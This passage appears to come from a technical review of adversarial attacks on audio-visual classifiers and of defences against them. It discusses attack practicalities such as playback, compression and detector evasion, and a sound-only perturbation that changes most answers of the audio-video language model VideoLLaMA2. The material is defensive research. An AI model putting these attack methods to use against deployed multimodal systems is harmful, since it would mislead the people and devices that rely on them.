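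The 2018 work reports a successful over-the-air attack on speech recognition systems that use recurrent networks, such as DeepSpeech, and describes it as the first of its kind. It also points out that a single broadcast can reach every device within earshot. A speech recogniser outputs a sequence of words, whereas an attacker who wants a camera to miss breaking glass needs only one wrong label. That may make the camera easier to attack, but the breaking glass can be much louder than the perturbation at the microphone.

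The slides for the 2022 paper by Li and colleagues mention another attack on a voice device, "adversarial music" aimed at Amazon's Alexa. Both examples concern speech systems, so they show that playback can work, but not how well it would work on a sound-event classifier. Tian and Xu, Zhang and colleagues, and Li and colleagues in both their papers all altered digital inputs in their experiments on fused classifiers. A useful test would play a perturbation in several rooms while a camera records the event, and compare the results with those for ordinary noise at the same volume.

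Some attacks on sound classifiers alter the spectrogram, which the attacker would have to convert back to sound before playback. *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (2019) describes earlier work on music genres, in which Kereliuk and colleagues used the Griffin-Lim algorithm to ensure that this conversion was possible. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts a guess at the missing phase until the waveform's spectrogram is close to the desired one. The match is usually imperfect, so the attacker has to check that the perturbation still works after the conversion.

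An attacker who uploads a file doesn't have to play the sound through a loudspeaker in a room, but the platform still compresses the file. Audio formats such as MP3 discard components that listeners are unlikely to hear, and a faint perturbation may consist largely of such components. Video compression can also remove faint patterns from the frames. An attacker can compress the file before testing it on a surrogate, but may not know the platform's compression settings.

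### Sound-only attacks on audio-video-language models

*SoundBreak* combines a universal perturbation, a sound-only attack and a test of transfer, but the models it attacks answer questions about videos rather than label events. A single perturbation, computed on VideoLLaMA2 and used for all clips, changed 96.03% of that model's correct answers on AVQA, a multiple-choice test. The attack left the video and the question unchanged. The perturbation had about four times the energy of the recording (a scale-invariant signal-to-noise ratio of −6.23 dB).

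The same perturbation changed only 13.80% of correct answers on Music-AVQA, a set of questions about musical performances. Another perturbation, trained on Music-AVQA, changed 89.07% of correct answers on that dataset but only 2.30% on AVQA. A perturbation that works across one collection of clips can therefore be nearly useless on another, so an attacker may need training clips that resemble the target's.

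Transfer between models was also poor, but the published comparison is for a much weaker attack. That attack succeeded on 10.27% of the questions VideoLLaMA2 had answered correctly, and on 4.61% and 3.62% for two Qwen models. The comparison doesn't show how often the attack with the 96% success rate would have worked on the Qwen models. Zhang and colleagues had much better results with VideoLLaMA2 as the target. They perturbed both the sound and the images, fitted the perturbation to each clip and used several event classifiers as surrogates. VideoLLaMA2 named the wrong sound source in 74 of 100 clips, compared with 41 for the best existing attack, but they don't report how many it would have got wrong without perturbation.

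*SoundBreak* also includes one measurement on a sound-event network, PANN, which was trained to recognise the events in AudioSet. A perturbation computed on VideoLLaMA2's audio encoder lowered the cosine similarity between clean and attacked features to 0.50 in that encoder and to 0.62 in PANN. PANN's features clearly changed, but the experiment didn't measure how often its labels changed.

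## Which defences protect against an attack on one stream?

A sound-only attack can't lower the accuracy of a classifier that ignores the sound, so high accuracy under such an attack doesn't show that a defence works. Tian and Xu ran into this problem when they tested prototype conformity loss, a defence that pulls the clips of each class together in feature space and pushes different classes apart. With this defence, their fused classifier labels 81.73% of the MIT-MUSIC videos correctly under sound-only FGSM, compared with 51.92% without it. But the defence lowers accuracy on unattacked videos from 88.46% to 83.65%, and accuracy under image-only FGSM from 45.19% to 37.50%. Attacking the sound as well as the images makes the defended classifier mislabel only one more video, so it evidently relies almost entirely on the images.

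### A score for one-sided classifiers

The average accuracy over the three attacks (sound-only, image-only and joint) rewards this shortcut. Tian and Xu therefore devised the *relative improvement*, which also counts the change in clean accuracy:

$$\mathrm{RI} = (\text{clean} + \text{average under attack})_{\text{defended}} - (\text{clean} + \text{average under attack})_{\text{undefended}} .$$

Under joint FGSM, the classifier with prototype conformity loss gets 36.54% right, so its average under attack is $(81.73 + 37.50 + 36.54)/3 = 51.92$. The undefended classifier's average is 37.50, which gives

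$$\mathrm{RI} = (83.65 + 51.92) - (88.46 + 37.50) = 9.61 .$$

An image-only classifier, which takes the shortcut to its limit, scores −9.29.

The penalty is too small when the attack is strong. Under MIM, the image-only classifier has a positive score on all three datasets (16.03 on MIT-MUSIC, 12.49 on Kinetics-Sounds and 11.43 on AVE). On Kinetics-Sounds, it loses 6.3 points of clean accuracy but gains 18.8 points in average accuracy under attack, because the attack leaves the undefended classifier with almost no accuracy.

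A classifier that ignores one stream is unaffected by attacks on that stream, so accuracy is harder to inflate when it is measured under whichever of the two single-stream attacks does more damage. By that measure, the undefended fused classifier is more accurate than the image-only one on all three datasets.

### Separated features and a memory bank

Tian and Xu's defence has two parts. The first adds the cosine similarity of the sound and image features to the training loss, so training pushes the two apart. The features are never negative, so the similarity is lowest, at zero, when no position is nonzero in both vectors, as with $(3, 0, 1, 0)$ for the sound and $(0, 2, 0, 1)$ for the images. Tian and Xu reason that each stream then forms tighter, better separated groups of clips, which makes it harder for an attacker to push a clip across a boundary.

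The second part tries to clean the features when the classifier runs. A memory bank $M_a$ stores the sound features of $K$ clean training clips, and a second bank does the same for the images. The defence approximates an incoming sound feature $f_a^{adv}$ as a combination of a few stored ones:

$$\min_{\alpha_a}\; \|f_a^{adv} - M_a\alpha_a\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\alpha_a\|_1, \qquad f_a^{*} = M_a\alpha_a .$$

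The last term, with $\lambda = 0.1$, favours combinations with few clips. Any part of the perturbation that looks unlike clean sound should disappear. But an attack that makes a cello's features resemble a violin's can survive, since the bank also contains violins. Tian and Xu found it better to average the cleaned feature with the original, so even a perfect reconstruction would leave half of the attack's change to the feature.

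The table gives accuracy in per cent on MIT-MUSIC under FGSM with a budget of 0.06.

| Defence | Clean | Sound attacked | Images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 88.46 | 51.92 | 45.19 | 15.38 |
| features pushed together | 89.42 | 52.88 | 45.19 | 31.73 |
| features pushed apart | 91.35 | 70.19 | 46.15 | 36.54 |
| memory bank | 89.42 | 53.85 | 50.00 | 20.19 |
| features pushed apart, with memory bank | 90.38 | 73.08 | 53.85 | 42.31 |

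Pushing the features apart protects 19 of the 104 videos against the sound attack but only one against the image attack. The memory bank alone protects two against the sound attack and five against the image attack. Pushing the features together also doubles accuracy under the joint attack, so separating them can't be the whole reason for the gain under that attack.

MIM is harder on the defended images than on the defended sound. On MIT-MUSIC, the full defence's accuracy is 9 points lower under MIM than under FGSM when the sound is attacked, but 26 points lower when the images are attacked:

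| Dataset | Defence | Clean | Sound attacked | Images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-MUSIC | none | 88.46 | 20.19 | 16.35 | 0.00 |
| MIT-MUSIC | prototype conformity loss | 83.65 | 79.81 | 17.31 | 17.31 |
| MIT-MUSIC | full defence | 90.38 | 64.42 | 27.88 | 18.27 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | none | 72.42 | 11.18 | 9.63 | 0.32 |
| Kinetics-Sounds | prototype conformity loss | 64.50 | 62.98 | 20.26 | 19.97 |
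| Kinetics-Sounds | full defence | 71.33 | 44.72 | 16.04 | 9.99 |
| AVE | none | 70.40 | 15.17 | 10.20 | 0.25 |
| AVE | prototype conformity loss | 61.94 | 61.44 | 7.21 | 6.97 |
| AVE | full defence | 71.39 | 52.99 | 14.43 | 11.44 |

The full defence barely lowers clean accuracy, but it widens the gap between the streams. On Kinetics-Sounds, the gap grows from 1.6 to 28.7 points, because the defence mainly protects the sound and the images were already slightly weaker. An attacker who can choose the stream would attack the images and still make most predictions wrong. Against such an attacker, prototype conformity loss is the better defence on Kinetics-Sounds, although it lowers clean accuracy by 8 points. Its relative improvement there is also higher, at 19.44 compared with 15.45 for the full defence.

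A retest by Yang and colleagues suggests that the gain against sound attacks does not come from a shift towards the images. In their Kinetics-Sounds classifier, where sound is the weaker stream, the defence nearly tripled accuracy under sound-only PGD, while the classifier relied on the sound about as much as before. Accuracy under image-only PGD fell by 4 points. The defence therefore narrows the gap in this classifier but widens it in Tian and Xu's, and in both it mainly protects the sound. On UCF101, with frames and optical flow as inputs, the defence lowered accuracy under joint PGD from 43.1% to 24.3%.

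Tian and Xu don't state whether their attacks computed gradients through the memory bank. An *adaptive attack*, one designed against the defence in use, would do this, and it could because their reconstruction algorithm is differentiable. If their attacks skipped the bank, the accuracies they report for the full defence are too high.

### Dropping the inconsistent stream

The defence in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* looks for the attacked stream and leaves it out. It keeps the encoders as they are and adds two parts. An *odd-one-out network* compares the features of all the streams and estimates the probability that each has been attacked, plus the probability that none has. A fusion layer then combines several small networks, one that uses every stream and others that each leave one out. For three streams with features $z$, the output is

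$$z_{out} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} o_i(z)\, e_i(z),$$

where $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ each ignore one stream, $e_4$ uses all three, and $o_i$ is the corresponding probability. If the network is 85% sure that someone has attacked the sound, the part that never receives the sound gets 85% of the weight. The other parts still receive it, so a little of the perturbation gets through.

Training uses each clip in its clean form and with only the sound or only the images attacked. The attacks are computed against the current version of the whole defended model, including the detector. Training updates only the new parts, which limits the computation needed when the encoders are large. On EPIC-Kitchens, however, the new parts are larger than the frozen encoders, with 57.9 million parameters compared with 30.8 million.

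The table gives verb accuracy on EPIC-Kitchens in per cent. The two older defences also train on clips with one attacked stream. One passes the joined features through an extra linear network, and the other multiplies each stream's features by a learned gate. The last row gives results for classifiers trained without the attacked stream, which corresponds to perfect detection.

| Fusion | Clean | Frames attacked | Motion attacked | Sound attacked |
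|---|---|---|---|---|
| concatenation, no defence | 59.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| additional linear network | 61.2 | 22.3 | 25.4 | 20.4 |
| gates | 60.9 | 26.0 | 35.9 | 21.3 |
| odd-one-out | 61.5 | 48.0 | 48.5 | 46.5 |
| attacked stream left out | – | 55.8 | 50.0 | 53.9 |

Verb accuracy is nearly the same whichever stream is attacked, and accuracy on clean inputs doesn't fall. Noun accuracy is still lowest when the frames are attacked, at 24.2%, compared with 35.6% for the motion and 33.3% for the sound. Part of that difference is unavoidable, since a classifier trained without the frames gets only 31.4% of the nouns right.

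The detector identifies an attacked sound stream 84.7% of the time, attacked motion 88.6% and attacked frames 73.4%. It recognises only 66.8% of clean clips as clean, but a false alarm usually does little harm because two clean streams remain. Detection is essential to this defence, because verb accuracy under every attack fell to 0.0% when the researchers replaced the detector with a random choice.

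The trained detector mattered less in the experiment on film reviews. Under an attack on the sound, accuracy was 73.2% with the detector and 74.5% with a random choice in its place. Training the fusion layer was evidently enough to resist that attack, although the random version was less accurate on clean reviews (75.4%, compared with 82.0% for the detector).

In these attacks, the attacker had full knowledge of the defence. When the attacker instead computed the sound perturbation on a separate sound-only classifier, the two defences looked almost equal, with the gated model keeping 55.6% verb accuracy and the odd-one-out model 56.6%. With access to the defended model, the attacker reduced these to 21.3% and 46.5%.

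The adaptive attack maximises only the classification loss, in ten steps. A more direct attack would also favour perturbations that make the detector identify a clean stream as the attacked one. The experiments do not include attacks on two streams at once, which the paper leaves to future work. Editing a video's frames normally changes the optical flow too, so the sound is the only clean stream left, and the detector might drop it because it does not match the other two.

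### Finding the attacked stream among two

When a classifier uses three streams, such as frames, motion and sound, a defence can rely on the two that agree. If the frames and motion both indicate a cello but the sound indicates a violin, the attacker probably changed the sound. With only images and sound, a disagreement doesn't reveal which one the attacker changed. Frames that indicate a cello and sound that indicates a violin could come from a cello clip with attacked sound or a violin clip with attacked frames.

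A detector for two streams would have to recognise an attacked stream from that stream alone, for example because its features look unlike those of any clean clip. An adaptive attacker can evade the detector by searching for a perturbation that makes the stream's features resemble those of a real violin. Another problem is that the streams can disagree when neither has been attacked, since a video may show a cellist while someone off camera plays the violin. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* reports that its detector works less well when the streams share less information, and all its tests use three streams.

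Tian and Xu's single-stream classifiers give an idea of how accurate a system would be on Kinetics-Sounds if, after detecting an attack, it relied entirely on the stream it judged clean. Under MIM, its accuracy in per cent would be as follows.

| Choice of stream | Sound attacked | Images attacked |
|---|---|---|
| always right | 66.08 | 35.99 |
| right half the time, at random | 33.09 | 20.88 |
| always wrong | 0.10 | 5.77 |
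| no detector, undefended fusion | 11.18 | 9.63 |

Choosing at random which stream to trust gives higher accuracy on attacked clips than the undefended classifier, provided that the attacker can't influence the choice. Choosing at random for every clip, attacked or not, would reduce clean accuracy to about 51%, compared with 72.42% for fusion. If the system uses a detector to choose and the attacker can make it pick the wrong stream, the system does worse than one with no defence.

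### Training on blended clips

Training can make detection unnecessary by making the classifier itself less sensitive to attacks. Mix-up, a standard way to smooth the boundaries between classes, trains the classifier on blends of two clips. A clip that is 70% cello and 30% violin, in both sound and images, is labelled 0.7 cello and 0.3 violin.

In 2022, Li and colleagues restricted the blending to classes with a density above 8 and a convexity below 0.5, by their own measures. Both classes in a blend must meet these limits. They aimed to fill in classes that have many clips in their outer shell but an irregular shape. They tested the defended classifier under joint PGD on AudioSet and compared it with adversarial training.

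| Training | Clean mAP | mAP, both attacked | Share of mAP lost | AUC, both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.427 | 0.182 | 57% | 0.889 |
| guided mix-up | 0.424 | 0.234 | 45% | 0.891 |
| adversarial training | 0.397 | 0.199 | 50% | 0.900 |

Mix-up has a higher mAP under attack than adversarial training, and it lowers mAP on clean clips by 0.003 instead of 0.030. It also takes less computation, because training doesn't have to compute attacks. However, adversarial training has the higher area under the ROC curve, a measure that mix-up barely improves. Li and colleagues used a fast version of adversarial training, which is a fairly weak form of that defence.

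On Kinetics-Sounds, mix-up lowered clean accuracy from 86.5% to 85.5% and raised accuracy under the joint attack from 5.0% to 15.2%. mAP also rose, from 0.513 to 0.734, but AUC fell from 0.824 to 0.623. AUC is higher than mAP in every other row of the results, so the two mix-up values may have been swapped. Even if they were, AUC would still be lower than without the defence.

These tests attack both streams together, so they don't show whether mix-up narrows the gap. They also leave out ordinary mix-up, without the choice of classes, so the gain can't be attributed to the density and convexity measures. Yang and colleagues later tested multimodal mix-up on Kinetics-Sounds, attacking one stream at a time. Mix-up raised accuracy by 3.7 points under sound-only PGD and by 1.0 under image-only PGD, so the gap stayed almost as wide.

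### Larger margins and new weights

Yang and colleagues based their defence, certifiable robust multi-modal training (CRMT), on their lower bound for the size of a successful perturbation. The bound rises if both streams have large margins and the classifier gives less weight to a stream that changes quickly with its input. In an ordinary final layer, the same numbers determine both a stream's margin and its weight, so improving one can worsen the other.

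CRMT separates them. In each stream $m$, every label $k$ has a vector $\tilde W_k^m$ of length 1, perpendicular to those of all the other labels. The stream's score for the label is $s_k^m = \tilde W_k^m f_m$, and a separate number $w_k^m$ sets how much that score counts:

$$z_k = w_k^a s_k^a + w_k^v s_k^v + b_k .$$

The first step of training adds a penalty to the usual loss. For one clip with true label $y$, it is

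$$L_1 = \log\left(\frac{\sum_{k\neq y} e^{s_k^a}}{e^{s_y^a}} + \frac{\sum_{k\neq y} e^{s_k^v}}{e^{s_y^v}}\right).$$

Suppose the sound stream gives the cello a score of 3, the violin 1 and the trumpet 0, while the image stream gives them 1, 0.5 and 0. The fractions are then 0.19 for the sound and 0.97 for the images. The images account for 84% of the sum, so lowering the penalty mostly means improving the image stream's scores. Ordinary joint training instead neglects one stream once the other has made the loss small.

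The second step freezes everything except the weights $w$ and adjusts them to raise the bound, which for a rival label $j$ is

$$\frac{z_y - z_j}{\sqrt{\sum_{m}\big(w_y^m\tilde\tau_y^m + w_j^m\tilde\tau_j^m\big)^2}} ,$$

where $\tilde\tau_k^m$ limits how fast the stream's score for label $k$ can change. Take the violin as the rival, with $b$ at zero and limits of 3 for the sound and 1 for the images. Halving the sound's weights, from 1 to 0.5, changes the bounds as follows.

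| Sound weight | Joint attack | Sound only | Images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The joint bound rises slightly. The gap between the streams shrinks, but mostly because the images become easier to attack. The second step also depends on the input's scale. If the sound were stored at ten times the scale, raising its weight would increase the bound instead.

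CRMT improved every published measure on Kinetics-Sounds. Clean accuracy rose by 11.5 points, accuracy under sound-only PGD by 21.7 and accuracy under image-only PGD by 6.6. The image result suggests that the benefit of CRMT's first step outweighed any harm its second step did to the images. The gap in accuracy between the two attacks narrowed from 50.6 to 35.5 points, but sound was still much easier to attack.

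In an ablation on UCF101, the perpendicular vectors alone didn't improve robustness, but each of the two steps did, especially against larger perturbations. The transformer on VGGSound received only the first step, and its accuracy under joint PGD rose only slightly, from 32.6% to 34.0%.

### Training on attacked clips

CRMT works best when combined with adversarial training. The table shows how much each contributes, using Yang and colleagues' PGD results on Kinetics-Sounds. The first two columns of figures are for the single-stream attacks, with a budget of 1.0, and the last is for the joint attack, with a budget of 0.5.

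| Training method | Gap between streams, points | Share of clean accuracy lost to the sound attack | Accuracy, both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 50.6 | 83% | 26.8 |
| mix-up | 47.9 | 78% | 32.7 |
| feature separation and memory bank | 26.2 | 50% | 37.6 |
| CRMT | 35.5 | 57% | 46.8 |
| CRMT with mix-up | 38.4 | 57% | 49.1 |
| adversarial training | 26.3 | 44% | 50.7 |
| CRMT with adversarial training | 23.4 | 39% | 60.2 |

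Adversarial training alone protects the sound better than CRMT alone. It lowered clean accuracy on AudioSet but not here (65.6%, compared with 64.3% for ordinary training), so the effect seems to depend on the dataset and how training computes the attacks. Adding CRMT raises clean accuracy to 76.2%, which accounts for much of the remaining gain.

Adversarial training accounts for even more of the robustness on the other datasets. Under joint PGD, it reaches 40.9% accuracy on VGGSound and 59.8% on UCF101, and CRMT adds only about half a percentage point to each.

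Its drawback is the computation needed to create a new attack for each clip at every stage of training, over many frames and several seconds of sound. Zhang and colleagues reduce this by sharing perturbations. They divide a clip into segments, randomly pick some of the frames and sound samples in each, and compute one perturbation that works on all those picked. They then apply it to the rest of the segment. Picking more of the segment improves the defence but takes longer, with little further benefit beyond a certain share.

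The defence also varies the difficulty of training, because adversarial training can produce a classifier that resists only the attack it has seen. Each training cycle starts by using a small part of each clip, switching off few neurons in the fusion layer and taking few attack steps. All three then increase together, making the attacks harder until the next cycle starts.

### Defended classifiers under stronger attacks

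Mix-up, CRMT and adversarial training change only the weights, so an ordinary white-box attack already takes them fully into account. Such an attack can still be too weak to reveal the damage that a better search would do. Yang and colleagues' joint attacks on VGGSound, all at a budget of 0.5, show which defences depend on this:

| Training method | Accuracy under one-step FGM | Accuracy under PGD |
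|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 15.7 | 5.6 |
| feature separation and memory bank | 18.7 | 11.5 |
| mix-up | 27.8 | 13.5 |
| CRMT | 24.8 | 12.4 |
| adversarial training | 41.3 | 40.9 |
| CRMT with adversarial training | 42.2 | 41.4 |

CRMT and mix-up lose about half of their remaining accuracy when the attacker takes more steps, while the two methods with adversarial training lose less than one percentage point. The defences without adversarial training looked more robust against the single-step attack largely because it often failed to find perturbations that would fool them.

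Zhang and colleagues tried a still stronger attack in 2025. Their joint attack combines temporal invariance and misalignment. They applied it, with full access to the weights, to eight Kinetics-Sounds models trained with each of several defences. Methods that include adversarial training beat Tian and Xu's feature separation and Li and colleagues' mix-up by 10.9%. Zhang and colleagues' own training method came first, 2.28% ahead of CRMT with adversarial training. They name the odd-one-out defence as a baseline but don't list it among the methods in this comparison.

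Their method's lead over CRMT is small, and the comparison favoured it because it trains on perturbations computed with the same loss as the test attack, while the standard adversarial training baseline uses PGD. A test with an attack that none of the methods had seen would be fairer.

The attack also may not test feature separation well. Its misalignment term lowers the similarity between the sound and image features, but this defence already lowers that similarity during training. The term may therefore have little effect, and an attack designed against this defence might do more damage. And because the attack perturbs both streams, the comparison doesn't show which defences would protect a classifier when only the sound is attacked.
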